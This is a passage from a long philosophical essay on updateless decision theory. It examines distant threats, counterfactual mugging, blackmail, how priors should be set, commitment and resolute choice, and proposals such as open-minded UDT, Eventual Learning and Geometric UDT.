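| How threateners arise | Refuse if few people yield; possibly yield if many do | No verdict without weights for other worlds |

### Too broad or too narrow

An agent that leaves strange worlds out of its prior to avoid distant threats can't learn that it is in one of those worlds. Suppose Alice gives the crazy predictor a probability of zero. Her policy is to dare, so she loses 10 every time she meets one. She will keep daring, because no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero.

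Demski's worry about Lizard World is that a prior broad enough to learn from also contains worlds that can stop a UDT agent from doing what works in its own world, however much evidence the agent has.

A commenter under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* asked whether this problem is specific to UDT. An ordinary Bayesian agent could start out convinced that a God who never intervenes on Earth will reward it after death for not eating apples, and it would then avoid apples all its life. The commenter wondered why a reasonable prior wouldn't solve the problem in both cases.

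The comparison is partly fair, since bad priors can ruin any agent. But the apple-avoider keeps its belief only because nothing it sees before death could be evidence against it. If it found good evidence that no such God exists, it would start eating apples. A UDT agent might still avoid them for the sake of the world where that God exists, so it needs a better prior than an updateful agent does.

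Asking for a reasonable prior also raises the question of what makes one reasonable. Accuracy alone can't be the standard, because the most accurate prior for counterfactual mugging would assign probability one to the coin's actual outcome, and an agent with that prior would refuse to pay. According to Demski, on the usual verdict a probability of one half is correct in some further sense, even though the coin lands one way or the other.

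Demski has an imaginary critic propose that people building a UDT agent give it exactly their own prior. A broader prior would lead the agent to make sacrifices for worlds they don't believe in, and a prior that included too much knowledge would lead it to turn down trades they would have endorsed. But nobody can write down their own prior in full. People might have views about coins and blackmailers, but few could say what weight they gave to Lizard World before they learned anything.

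### Credences or degrees of caring

When a UDT agent gives weight to a world that it knows isn't its own, what does the weight mean? Dai considered four interpretations:

- Only one world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is.
- All the worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one the agent is in.
- Some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real each one is.
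- All the worlds are real, and the weights measure how much the agent cares about each.

Dai found all of them arbitrary but leaned towards the last. It is hard to see how someone who has observed nothing could justify one set of beliefs over another, whereas people are allowed to have arbitrary values.

Under the first two interpretations, an agent that gives in to a distant threatener is acting on probabilities it no longer believes. If the weights measure how much the agent cares about each world, its behaviour makes more sense, because the punishment would happen in a real world that it still cares about. Learning which world it is in need not change how much it cares about the others, just as someone who learns that she lives in France needn't stop caring about people in Chile.

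Dai's 2007 posts reach a similar conclusion through a thought experiment. A mad scientist has uploaded your brain into a computer and will support your family if you correctly guess whether a fair ten-sided die landed on 0. If it did, he makes 90 extra copies of you before you answer. There are then 91 copies of you in the universe where the die shows 0, and one in each of the nine where it doesn't. If you think you are equally likely to be any of the hundred, you should be 91% confident that the die shows 0. Dai would still guess that it doesn't, because his family then gets support in nine universes instead of one. He concluded that his choice should depend on the weight of the outcomes it affects, and that this weight can simply reflect how much he cares about them. A commenter replied that the 91% might be perfectly correct, as long as you remember that your family is supported only once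 per universe, however many copies of you guess right.

One worry is that an agent could too easily adjust what it cares about. Another commenter asked why he shouldn't adopt a "wishful thinking" prior that favours worlds where everything turns out as he wants. Similarly, an agent could free itself from threats by ceasing to care about worlds that contain threateners. Dai answered that people don't choose what they care about in this way, any more than they choose to assign infinite utility to everything. He asked whether someone who became convinced that all possible worlds were real would start spending all their money on lottery tickets. If not, they probably already care more about simple worlds.

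This reply seems right about people, but it leaves very little to say to an agent with unusual weights. As Matolcsi insists, someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is in the next room is wrong, and doesn't just have different tastes. But if weights are degrees of caring, an agent that cares enormously about Lizard World makes no mistake when it pays to please the lizards. UDT's verdict on a distant threat then partly reflects the agent's values, so another agent can reject it without disagreeing about any fact.

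A fixed set of weights also cannot represent an agent that cares only about its own world, whichever that turns out to be. Once it learned which world it was in, it would stop caring about the others and refuse every distant demand, as an updateful agent does.

### Ignorance of mathematics

All these priors leave open how much mathematics the agent should know when it evaluates its policies. In Demski's mugging on a digit of π, Omega uses a binary digit instead of a coin. With the earlier figures, suppose Omega asks for $100 if the digit is 1, and pays $1,000 if the digit is 0 and the agent would have paid on 1. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit, and thinks 0 and 1 equally likely, expects to gain $450 from a policy of paying. But if the digit is 1 and the agent's prior already contains all of arithmetic, paying can only lose it $100, so it refuses, even though it would still pay if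 Omega tossed a coin.

The best argument for paying is about many digits taken together. If Omega plays this game a thousand times, using a different digit each time and choosing the digits without regard to their values, about half of them will be 0. An agent that always pays loses about $50,000 and receives about $500,000, while one that always refuses gets nothing. This argument doesn't justify paying every week forever on a single digit, because no other digits would make up the loss.

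Even the argument from many digits assumes that the agent responds to every digit in the same way. An agent that could check the digits might refuse whenever Omega truthfully reports a 1, and pay only if Omega reports a 1 when the digit is 0. An honest Omega never makes a false report, so this agent never pays. But if Omega decides whom to reward only by working out how the agent would respond to hearing "1", the agent collects $1,000 for every 0. To prevent this, Omega would have to work out what the agent would do if the agent's own calculation also gave 1. That means asking what would happen if mathematics were different, and it isn't clear that this question has an answer.

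Wyeth objects that an agent that stays ignorant of mathematics may follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about a calculation. Distant threats show how bad this could be. For example, a threatener might exist only if a certain digit is 0, and take away 1,000 unless the agent would pay 100 if the digit were 1. An agent that assigned each value a probability of one half before calculating the digit will pay even after it finds that the digit is 1, though this means that no possible world contains the threatener.

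But a UDT agent's prior can't include every mathematical fact. According to LessWrong, the agent models itself as an algorithm and doesn't know in advance what it will do, since that is what it is trying to work out. If its prior already included the output of its own algorithm, every other policy would have a probability of zero. The prior must also leave out a responsive threatener's prediction. He predicts by running the agent's algorithm, so the result is a mathematical fact too, and the agent has to treat it as undecided to see that refusing would deter him.

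So the agent must be uncertain about its own output and whatever depends on it, but this doesn't show that it should also ignore what it knows about π. Nobody has a satisfactory general theory of which facts the agent should treat as uncertain. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, which concerns agents that assign probabilities to mathematical statements, notes that choosing a policy from the prior works well for ordinary Bayesian uncertainty. Extending the method to uncertainty about mathematics has been much harder.

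A commenter under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* tentatively suggested a compromise for the weekly mugging, under which you would stop paying on the day you would have learned the digit of π if Omega had never appeared. You might stop within days if Omega had chosen the third binary digit after the point, which anyone can work out on paper, but you would keep paying for the rest of your life if it had chosen a digit that no computer will ever reach.

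## What the ex ante justification rests on

Suppose an agent has settled on a prior and calculated correctly. In one case, it knows that the distant threatener's world isn't the actual one, yet its policy still requires it to give up 100. In another case, it is holding a blackmailer's letter, and its policy requires it to refuse and accept ruin. In both cases the agent can see that another act would leave it better off, so anyone who thinks it should stick to the policy needs to give a reason.

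### What is true by definition

A common defence of UDT is that its agents end up with more utility. This has to be true when judged by the prior, because UDT selects the policy with the highest expected utility under the prior. Updateful agents can make the same claim about the posterior. In Chicken with a 5% chance of a crazy predictor, daring is the better policy by the prior, but swerving is better once the predictor has dared. Each theory does best by the measure that defines it, so neither result is a reason to prefer that measure.

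Threats often force a choice between the two measures, though most decisions don't. The definition of expected utility doesn't determine which measure should take priority when they conflict.

Stastny (2023), in *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, therefore asks what could motivate someone who didn't start out as a UDT agent to act like one. The motive has to rest on "non-tautological grounds", because departing from the updateful choice means, by definition, doing something that looks bad from one's current perspective. Stastny finds four possible motives, which don't all lead to the same behaviour.

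### Commitments the agent would have made

An agent that foresaw the researcher with the virus would have bound itself never to pay him. An agent can't foresee every such problem, but it can make a general commitment to do whatever it would have wanted to bind itself to do, had it known about the problem when it made this commitment. If it followed some updateful theory X until then, it now follows what Stastny calls "Son of X".

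When an agent has really made this commitment, the argument needs only the modest premise that a commitment made for good reasons still counts when the time comes to act on it. Stastny considers this version of UDT relatively unproblematic, but it doesn't cover problems that began before the general commitment. If Omega turned up with its coin before you made it, you were "born into" the problem, and becoming Son of X afterwards gives you no reason to pay. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) sets the same limit. It holds that an agent should become updateless with respect to the prior it has when it makes the change, and can keep everything it learned before then. The agent can therefore disregard a loss that would have looked certain only from an earlier standpoint it never occupied.

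The date of the prediction can matter. Suppose a blackmailer studied you last year and you made your commitment last week. Son of CDT pays him, because last week's commitment can't have caused last year's conclusion. Son of EDT can still refuse, because becoming the sort of agent that refuses is evidence about what he concluded.

Against a distant threatener, the argument works only for worlds that were still open when the agent committed itself. Take the threatener whose world a hundred coin flips all but ruled out. An agent that made its commitment before the flips has to pay. One that made it afterwards owes nothing, though the two now have the same evidence. This would be a strange thing for rationality to depend on in general, but it is perfectly normal for commitments. (For Son of CDT there is a further condition. The threatener's prediction must be an effect of the commitment, so a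 threatener who worked out the agent's behaviour independently gets nothing.)

The argument is much weaker for an agent that would have committed itself but never did. It needs the further premise that a commitment nobody made can bind like a real one. Suppose you would have insured your house last January if you had thought of it, and the year has passed without a fire. You have no reason to send an insurer the premium now. A defender of UDT can point out that the insurer wouldn't have covered you, whereas Omega would have rewarded you for being disposed to pay. That difference is real, but the reward belongs to a world the agent knows isn't actual, and the original question was why such rewards should matter.

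### Agents that rewrite themselves

If an updateful agent can change how it makes decisions and expects to meet responsive blackmailers, it should turn itself into an agent that refuses them. The argument is that an updateful theory can hardly be right if agents who follow it would abandon it at the first opportunity.

The ex ante justification assumes that if it is rational to become a certain kind of agent, it is also rational to act as that kind of agent would. The philosopher Derek Parfit denied this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined two men on a desert island, one of whom has a bomb and has become a threat-fulfiller, someone who carries out his threats even when this is worse for him. He uses the bomb to make the other man work for him. The other man can end his slavery by openly becoming a threat-ignorer, who takes no notice of threats whatever the consequences. Parfit agreed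 that this change could be rational, because the man would probably never have to ignore an actual threat. But if the first man makes a threat anyway, ignoring it will kill them both, and Parfit thought that ignoring it would be irrational.

Rewards for having a disposition don't generally justify the acts it leads to. If a billionaire paid people to believe that the moon is hollow, acquiring the belief might be sensible, but the belief would still be false. Defenders of UDT can reply that the billionaire rewards the belief for its own sake, while a blackmailer cares only about what his victim will do. This reply strengthens the argument from self-modification, but defenders still have to show that if a disposition is worth acquiring, it is right to act on it.

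An agent that rewrites itself also relies on the beliefs it has at the time. If it has already ruled out the distant threatener's world, it has no reason to turn itself into something that pays him.

### Selves in other worlds

The payment also makes sense if the agent cares about the world it pays for, as it does on Dai's reading of the prior. Stastny notes that an EDT agent with such preferences can behave like a UDT agent without modifying itself, even if it was born into the problem, as long as it is confident enough that the other world exists. An orthodox CDT agent with the same preferences can't, because its actions have no effect there.

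Of the four motives, this one works best in the case of the distant threatener. If he will torture people whom the agent cares about, the agent has a reason to pay him, regardless of when it learned which world it is in. But the payment is then ordinary spending on something the agent values, so it no longer shows that an agent should ignore what it has learned. The motive also doesn't help when the threatener would exist only if a digit of π were different. Stastny finds it nonsensical to have preferences about what happens in impossible worlds.

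One possible justification is that the selves in different worlds could agree to act as one because all of them gain. A commenter under Stastny's post suggests thinking of UDT as a set of contracts. Someone who knows that a digit of π is odd can bargain with a hypothetical self who knows that it is even, through a third self who doesn't know which it is. The third self takes both seriously, so each has some reason to take the other seriously.

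The trouble is that, as Demski says of counterfactual mugging, the side that benefits has nothing to offer the side that pays. When the agent pays a distant threatener, one self loses 100 so that another escapes a terrible punishment, and the first gets nothing in return. Refusing a nearby blackmailer has the same structure. If he threatens 9 refusers in every 10,000 by mistake, those nine suffer for the sake of 9,991 others who never hear from him. All of them might have agreed to this before they knew which they would be. But the nine do know, and they are asking whether that earlier standpoint has any authority over them.

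### Many cases and one case

An average matters more when someone actually experiences it. If Alice plays a thousand games of Chicken and 5% of the predictors are crazy, she loses about 500 in crashes if she always dares and 1,000 if she always swerves. She has a good reason to dare even if she cares only about her own world. An engineer who builds a thousand Alices for one game each has the same reason to make them dare, although fifty of them will crash.

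This argument needs a real series of cases, with frequencies close to the prior. Some distant threats would meet that condition. One example would be a million possible threateners, each of whom exists only if a separate one-in-a-million lottery came out in his favour. Each demands 100 and threatens a loss of one billion if the agent refuses. An agent that always pays spends about 100 million and averts, on average, one real punishment. Nearly all its payments prevent nothing, but it comes out about 900 million ahead.

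If all million demands depend on the same lottery, and the agent knows that the lottery came out the other way, the agent spends 100 million and averts nothing. A distant world that the agent has ruled out is like that lottery. We can still average over possible worlds, but the weights are the agent's prior, so the argument is again that the policy does best by the prior.

### Doubts about oneself and about rival theories

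Stastny's two remaining motives are less direct. One is the suspicion that you are the simulation Omega uses to make its prediction, which can give even a CDT agent born into the problem a reason to pay. But a coarse simulation of a very capable agent, using little compute, might not respond as the agent would. Or, if you want paperclips, Omega could simulate a version of you that wants staplers. That version's response would show how your algorithm behaves, but neither of you would care about benefiting the other. With a distant threatener, the argument works only if you might really be inside his simulation. It gives you no reason to pay if he predicts you without running you, or if your evidence shows that you are somewhere else.

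The last route is to reject the other theories until only UDT is left. CDT agents take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, for example, and EDT agents pay in XOR blackmail. Stastny attributes most of this route's force to distrust of how updateful theories handle uncertainty about who and where one is. Some standard rules for assigning those probabilities, when combined with CDT or EDT, lead the agent to accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. A commenter replied that nobody can avoid the question, since any theory of belief needs a way to determine how likely you were, in each possible world, to exist and observe what you do.

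An argument by elimination works only if the surviving theory has no comparable defects. Paying forever because of a world one has ruled out looks like such a defect, so elimination can't justify updateless decision theory.

### Judging the act at hand

Schwarz doubts that updateless agents are more successful, because the answer depends on which agents one compares. In the blackmail case from Yudkowsky and Soares, refusing costs slightly less on average than paying. But among people who received the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1 million. Schwarz also points out that FDT, oddly, rates refusing highly because of scenarios in which no demand arrives and the agent therefore never refuses anything.

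In *Procreation*, he makes the same complaint about a whole life. You know that having children would make you miserable, but you have reason to think your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, you probably wouldn't exist. You would rather exist in misery than not at all, so FDT recommends having them. CDT agents in this situation live much better lives. A defender could reply that fewer CDT agents get to live. That is true from a standpoint before anyone's birth, but you aren't choosing from that standpoint.

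The philosopher William MacAskill turned the objection into a principle he called Guaranteed Payoffs: when you are certain what each option would give you, you should choose the one that gives you most. In his example, you are the last person in the universe and must take one of two boxes. Taking the right-hand box costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, put a bomb in the left-hand box if it expected you to take the right-hand one, and otherwise left it empty. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. You can see that there is a bomb in the left-hand box.

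Under FDT, you should take the left-hand box and burn to death. The same is true under UDT if the prior predates the prediction, unless dying is worse for you than losing $10²⁶. The case has the same structure as one in which a blackmailer mistakenly threatens a refuser, but here there is no blackmailer to resist, which makes it harder to admire the agent who takes the left-hand box.

Defenders of FDT reply that the outcomes held against it cannot occur. If the predictor is perfect, nobody sees the bomb and then takes the left-hand box. Likewise, a person who would refuse a perfectly responsive blackmailer never receives his letter. On this view, "refuse with the letter in hand" describes an impossible situation, so its payoff does not count against FDT.

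This reply fails for distant threats. An agent that has seen Omega's coin land heads can pay or refuse without contradicting anything it has observed, and so can an agent that has ruled out the distant threatener's world. Each agent knows both payoffs, could get either, and takes the lower one. The reply works for nearby cases only if the predictor is perfect, because some agents that refuse still get letters when the predictor makes mistakes.

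### One choice at a time

These objections rest on a view about what an agent controls. The philosopher Brian Hedden holds that the requirements of rationality apply to a person at a particular time, so what you should do now depends on what you believe and want now, and your earlier plans have no special authority. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, in which Schwarz discusses the philosopher Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, defends a similar view: you directly control only your present act and should treat your future acts like those of another person.

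Ahmed's example is a modified Newcomb's problem. The visible box is empty, and the closed box contains $100 if a very reliable predictor predicted that you would take only that box. After choosing, you must bet on whether the prediction was right. If you bet that it was right, you win $25 or lose $75, and if you bet that it was wrong, you win $75 or lose $25.

| What you do | Predicted to take one box | Predicted to take both |
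|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet the prediction was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take both boxes, bet the prediction was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

The second plan is $50 better whatever the predictor predicted, yet the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers leads you to carry out the first. When you choose your boxes, you know that you will later bet on the reliable predictor. Taking one box is best given that bet and your expectation that the predictor foresaw one-boxing. When you bet, your choice of boxes is in the past. You can never change both acts at once, so Schwarz thinks that the better plan has no bearing on what you should do. Similarly, in a Prisoner's Dilemma, it might be best for you to defect while your partner cooperates, but this is irrelevant if you can't choose for your partner.

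A UDT agent would choose the same two acts here, because it expects the prediction to match its policy, and in that case the first plan earns $125 and the second loses $25. So the example shows that an agent can coherently deny that a plan has any authority over its later choices, not that planning ahead goes wrong. Once such an agent has ruled out a distant threatener's world, it has no reason to sacrifice anything to him.

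### Sophisticated and resolute choosers

Such an agent needn't keep making plans and breaking them. If it is a sophisticated chooser, it works backwards from what it will want to do at each later point and considers only plans it expects to carry out. Before Omega tosses the coin, it foresees that it won't want to pay on heads, so it plans to refuse, and then refuses. It is dynamically consistent if "the best plan" means the best of the plans it will actually follow.

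The agent does give something up. A device that forced it to pay would be worth up to $450 to it before the toss. If the device costs $50, the agent should buy it, for an expected net gain of $400. If the agent faced the researcher with the virus, it would spend any amount under $100 million to make itself unable to pay. If nobody sells a device that does this, the agent ends up paying him.

A resolute chooser carries out a plan because it has settled on that plan. Edward McClennen, who developed the idea in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), gave a largely pragmatic defence: the resolute agent avoids using the resources that a sophisticated agent needs to bind itself. Real people seem capable of some of this, since many keep promises they could profitably break. But resolution explains only why an agent should stick to a plan it has adopted. UDT also tells agents to follow plans they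 never considered, evaluated from standpoints they may never have occupied.

David Gauthier, another philosopher who defended resolute choice, argued in the 1980s that if it is rational to intend to retaliate, it is rational to retaliate when deterrence has failed. By *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he had come to think that carrying out an adopted plan is rational only if it leaves the agent better off than if it had never adopted the plan.

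This test separates cases that UDT treats alike. In another of Parfit's examples, a driver finds you dying in the desert and will take you to town only if he predicts that you will pay him when you get there. Once in town, you would be richer if you didn't pay, but you would have died without the plan to pay, so under Gauthier's test you should pay. Under the same test, you should refuse to pay Omega after the coin lands heads, because without a plan to pay you would still have your $100. For the same reason, you should not pay a distant threatener whose world you have ruled out. If you plan to refuse blackmail and a blackmailer threatens you by mistake, the test no longer supports refusing, because you would have been better off with a plan to pay.

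The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has some sympathy with UDT. He would happily pay the driver, and he doesn't regard violating Guaranteed Payoffs as a decisive objection. Part of the dispute seems verbal to him, because everyone agrees that it would be good to commit to paying, and the remaining question is whether to call the payment rational or an irrational act that follows from a disposition worth having. His main worry is about which earlier standpoint the agent should adopt, because there may never have been a time when the agent knew Omega's rules but not how the coin would land.

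The dispute is less about words when it concerns distant threats. In the desert, if you have already made yourself someone who pays, you will pay whether or not paying is called irrational. But an agent that has ruled out the threatener's world and never committed to anything still has to decide whether to give up the 100.

### Would UDT choose itself?

Philosophers call a decision theory self-recommending if it is an acceptable choice of decision theory by its own standards. Sophisticated choice appears to fail this test, because before the coin toss a sophisticated chooser would rather be resolute. Defenders of UDT often assume that their theory passes.

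An idealised UDT agent can't gain by turning itself into another kind of agent if its surroundings respond only to its policy and it can evaluate every policy exactly. Any successor would follow some policy, and the agent has already compared that policy with its own. The result fails without the first condition, for example if someone punishes UDT agents for being UDT agents and rewards others who behave identically. Without the second, the agent has to judge successors whose reasoning it can't predict in detail.

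A tiling theorem shows that agents of some design would keep that design and pass it on to the agents they build. Demski knows of none for UDT, so the claim that UDT agents would leave themselves unmodified is only a conjecture. He doubts that it holds for an agent with a broad and ignorant prior. If people can see that such an agent will have trouble learning, the agent may see it too and modify itself. It may also modify itself out of ignorance.

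The critic in Demski's imaginary dialogue objects that an agent must trust its own prior, because the prior is the most accurate description of reality it can give. Demski answers that this is true only when the agent compares its prior with alternatives it can write down in full. Alice can think that Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers without knowing what they are, and she can think the same of the beliefs she will have next year. If the agent trusts its prior, being updateless is optimal wherever being updateful is, and also in some cases where being updateful is not. But the prior in a decision problem is good by stipulation, and a real agent has no such guarantee.

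### Three charges of exploitation

Critics sometimes say that a UDT agent that gives in to threats is exploitable. They may mean that it loses ex post, that its policy attracts threats, or that some other policy would have done better ex ante. One of these claims can be true of an agent without the others being true.

| Case | Loses ex post | Attracts threats | Another policy is better ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|
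| Pays a nearby threatener who threatens everyone | Yes | No | No |
| Swerves in Chicken when 20% of predictors are crazy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pays an unconditional distant threatener with enough weight | Yes | No | No |
| Pays the researcher with the virus to please the lizards | Yes | Yes | No |
| Swerves because it wrongly believes that 20% are crazy, when 5% are | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every agent that yields loses ex post, in the sense that it hands something over and gets nothing in return. Once a nearby threat has arrived, though, the agent usually couldn't have done better by refusing. The agent that pays a distant threatener could have, since it would have kept its 100 and suffered nothing.

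A policy attracts threats if threateners act because of it, as they do when a driver is known to swerve in Chicken. A policy of yielding attracts no threats if every threatener is unconditional, because they would have made the same threats to a refuser. The calculation already includes the harm from attracting threats.

The most serious charge is that another policy would have been better ex ante. UDT rules this out by definition if the agent has the right prior, has described the threatener correctly, and has considered every policy open to it. UDT also never chooses a dominated policy. If policy g does at least as well as policy f in every world, and better in some world with positive weight, then g has the higher expected utility. An updateful agent has no such guarantee, as its payment to the researcher with the virus shows.

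The charge can be correct when one of those conditions fails. If Alice believes that 20% of predictors are crazy when only 5% are, she loses 1,000 over a thousand games when she could have lost 500. An agent can also mistake a responsive blackmailer for an unconditional one if the blackmailer displays an irrevocable commitment that he made only after predicting that the agent would pay. And if Alice can keep a random choice secret from the normal predictors, she shouldn't always swerve, even if 20% of predictors are crazy. In each case, the remedy is to correct the description or the prior and calculate again.

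Someone who objects to paying a distant threatener can therefore argue that the threatener's world deserves less weight, or reject the ex ante standard for this case. Rejecting the standard makes it awkward to keep praising UDT agents for refusing blackmail after they have received the letter, since that refusal is also a mistake ex post. An actual commitment can separate the two cases. An agent that resolved, before any blackmailer studied it, never to pay blackmail has a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on UDT being true, and the same resolution gives it no reason to pay for a world it had already ruled out.

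## Theories that revise or limit the prior

A UDT agent may come to think that its prior was poor. The prior might have left out some kind of threatener, or given a distant world far too much weight. Several newer theories let the agent revise or limit its prior, but it is difficult to do this without losing UDT's protection against responsive blackmailers.

### Conceiving of something new

Macé and colleagues start from the difference between being uncertain about a possibility and being unaware of it. Someone who has never heard of a rule in a board game has no opinion about how likely the rule is. Conditioning on evidence can't fix this, so when the crazy type of predictor first occurs to Alice, she needs a new prior.

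A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and sticks to its plan. This isn't always possible, since a newly discovered rule might forbid the planned move. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have started with if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now. It then follows the best policy under that prior that is consistent with what it has already done.

This is still a form of updatelessness. Suppose you have seen Omega's coin land heads when you first think of No-mega, who rewards people for refusing Omega. Your new prior includes No-mega but still gives the coin an even chance of landing tails. With a prize of $1,000, you should go on paying Omega unless you think No-mega deserved a probability above 31% from the start.

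### Daring in order to be noticed

In Chicken, this kind of open-mindedness gives a normal predictor a new way to win. Alice has never thought of crazy predictors, so she plans to dare whatever happens and expects the predictor to swerve. He dares, and it then occurs to her for the first time that he might be crazy. If she decides she should have given this a probability of 20%, which is above her threshold of 10%, she swerves. If she decides on 5%, she dares, as a closed-minded Alice would.

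A normal predictor who foresees the 20% will dare because this gives Alice the idea. Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if some type of adversary does best by making the agent aware of something, and the policy the agent then adopts does worse against that adversary than the best policy it had before. Alice meets both conditions, since she gets −1 against the normal predictor when a policy of daring would have got her 0.

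Alice could avoid this by keeping her old plan whenever a revision would make her exploitable. The normal predictor would then swerve. But a crazy predictor would still dare, and she would crash into him even though she had now thought of him and considered him likely enough to swerve for. Under her revised prior, she would lose 2 on average by following this rule, instead of 1.

Alice is unexploitable here only if she dares every time, and that isn't the best policy ex ante once the crazy type is more than 10% likely. So no rule can guarantee both unexploitability and ex ante optimality. Macé and colleagues prefer ex ante optimality and think the alternative puts too much weight on avoiding exploitation. They seem to be right, provided that Alice trusts her revised prior. Her average loss of 1 already includes the losses to normal predictors, and she would have accepted those losses if she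 had known about both types from the beginning.

### How much weight a new threat should get

Kokotajlo objected that commitment races would simply start again. A threatener can do something the agent has never imagined, and the agent, though it refuses to update, will revise its prior to include such threats and then give in. One of the post's authors replied that others gain only by making the agent aware of things it would have wanted to know ex ante. An agent that had always known about such threateners would have yielded too.

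The reply is sound if the agent can work out what weight the new possibility deserved before anyone acted on it. If the agent reasons that such threateners must be common because it has met one, it is in effect updating on the threat, and it will yield as an updateful agent does. Macé and colleagues don't specify how to set priors, so their rule doesn't prevent this mistake.

Reverse Bayesianism is a partial method for revising a prior when an agent thinks of new possibilities. It keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities fixed. Suppose an agent thought that 5% of the people it might meet were unconditional threateners and 95% were responsive ones. It then thinks of people who never threaten anyone, and assigns them 20%. The old figures shrink to 4% and 76%. Unconditional threateners still make up 5% of all threateners, so the yielding inequality gives the same result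 as before.

But a new idea can change how the old possibilities compare. If the agent thinks of a school that trains extortionists to commit before they choose a victim, it should probably reconsider the 5% as well. Macé and colleagues note that Mahtani, and Steele and Stefánsson, have argued on these grounds that reverse Bayesianism can't be a general rule.

Adding possibilities later can cause problems even for agents that update. The term "open-minded" comes from a logic by Wenmackers and Romeijn, in which a Bayesian agent adds new statistical hypotheses as it learns. According to *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (2021), their version loses the usual guarantee that the agent's beliefs will eventually merge with the true hypothesis. The paper offers another version that keeps a form of this guarantee.

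Open-mindedness gives little protection against distant threateners. The agent still doesn't condition on its evidence, so it goes on paying any threatener whose world has enough weight. A stranger can also exploit the agent by describing a distant world it had never conceived of. If the agent decides that this world should have had a weight of one in a million, it will now give up 100 to avoid a loss of one billion there. Anyone who would receive the 100 therefore has a reason to tell the story. The agent can defend itself to some extent by also thinking of worlds where someone would punish the payment.

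Revision can also help the agent. In a comment under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one of the original authors explains that they also meant to allow changes that come from philosophical reflection on how to set priors. An agent that came to regard the Solomonoff prior as a mistake could stop paying a threatener it had paid for years.

Macé and colleagues list three possible reasons for an open-minded agent to give up its open-mindedness and bind itself to a fixed policy. Doing so could save computation, prevent the agent from being led to beliefs or preferences that it doesn't endorse now, or change how others respond to it. For example, a fixed policy may be easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective deterrent.

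### Letting old evidence count

Demski's two learning conditions deal directly with evidence. Let P₀ be the agent's prior and Pₙ the result of updating it on everything the agent has observed by time n.

Learning-UDT: for every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility under Pₙ.

Eventual Learning: at time t, the agent follows UDT with P_f(t) as its prior, where f(t) never decreases and eventually passes every limit.

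Learning-UDT's condition covers n = 0, so the agent must eventually do what is best under its original prior, P₀, and under every updated version of it. This is possible only if the same action eventually becomes best under all of them. That never happens in the weekly mugging on a single coin, because paying is always best under P₀ and refusing is always best under the versions that include the coin. The condition therefore restricts the prior, ruling out worlds that never stop reacting to what the agent does elsewhere. Demski left open whether a prior can satisfy the condition and still be broad enough to learn from.

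Eventual Learning changes the decision theory instead. If f(t) = t, the agent is completely updateful, so Demski has a slower function in mind. Suppose that f(t) = t/10, with time in weeks, and that in week 20 you see Omega's coin land on the losing side. Omega immediately starts asking you for $100 a week. You pay until week 200, when your working prior first includes the coin. By then you have made 180 payments, totaling $18,000. If the coin had landed the other way, you would have collected $1.8 million.

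If Omega tossed a new coin every week, you would never stop paying. The prior you use in week 200 dates from week 20 and contains no information about the week 200 coin. Demski wants this behaviour because you still benefit from being updateless about recent events.

The same rule eventually lets the agent stop paying a distant threatener. If a hundred coin flips rule out the threatener's world by week 20, the agent stops paying in week 200. But the delay grows with the agent's age, so if it ruled out his world in week 1,000, it would keep paying until week 10,000. Some of these payments may be useless even by the agent's early prior. If the threatener punishes anyone who ever stops, an agent that will stop in week 200 can't avert the punishment by paying until then, so it should foresee this and pay nothing.

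A nearby blackmailer can gain by waiting. An agent that receives a letter in week 100 uses its beliefs from week 10, which still include worlds where a refuser gets no letter, so it can refuse. In week 1,000 its prior includes the letter, and it yields if the threat is still open. A responsive blackmailer who can wait 900 weeks therefore has a reason to send the letter. Young agents are in more danger because the wait is shorter, and a letter sent in week 2 becomes part of the prior in week 20. The researcher with the virus would get nothing, since his deadline is only a day away.

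Demski doesn't endorse Eventual Learning as a requirement of rationality, and the imaginary critic in the same post objects to each condition. An agent that updates has a reason to modify itself. In the weekly mugging with one coin, and with each later week discounted by 0.1%, the agent would pay up to about $4.1 million just before the toss for a device that forced it to continue after week 200. If Learning-UDT excludes worlds that react to each other forever, it requires the agent to believe in a limit that reality may not have.

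Demski answered the first objection by saying that UDT has no tiling theorem either. That answer is now weaker, because *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport 2025) sketches basic tiling results for several versions of UDT. The comparison now depends partly on how realistic the conditions for those results are. In reply to the second objection, Demski suggests that an agent with limited computing power can believe in only finitely many connections between worlds at any one time. Some limit might then follow from the agent's own finiteness, without any assumption about reality.

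### Bargaining between hypotheses

A different approach replaces the average over the hypotheses in the prior with a formula for dividing benefits fairly, as if the hypotheses were parties to a negotiation. In a small example Demski gave in 2024, you have $500, and Omega will ask you for $100 up to five times because of a single coin toss. For each payment, you would have received $10,000 if the coin had landed the other way. The rule is to maximise the product of your final wealth in the two cases.

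| Times you pay | Wealth if the coin favours you | Wealth if it doesn't | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

An agent should pay twice and then refuse. UDT recommends paying all five times, because it sums the two sides and each payment raises the total by the same amount.

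*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) turns this idea into a full proposal. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on. It takes as its fallback b the policy that an updateful theory would choose. It then chooses the policy π that maximises the product of the gains over this fallback:

Π (EU(π | Hᵢ) − EU(b | Hᵢ))

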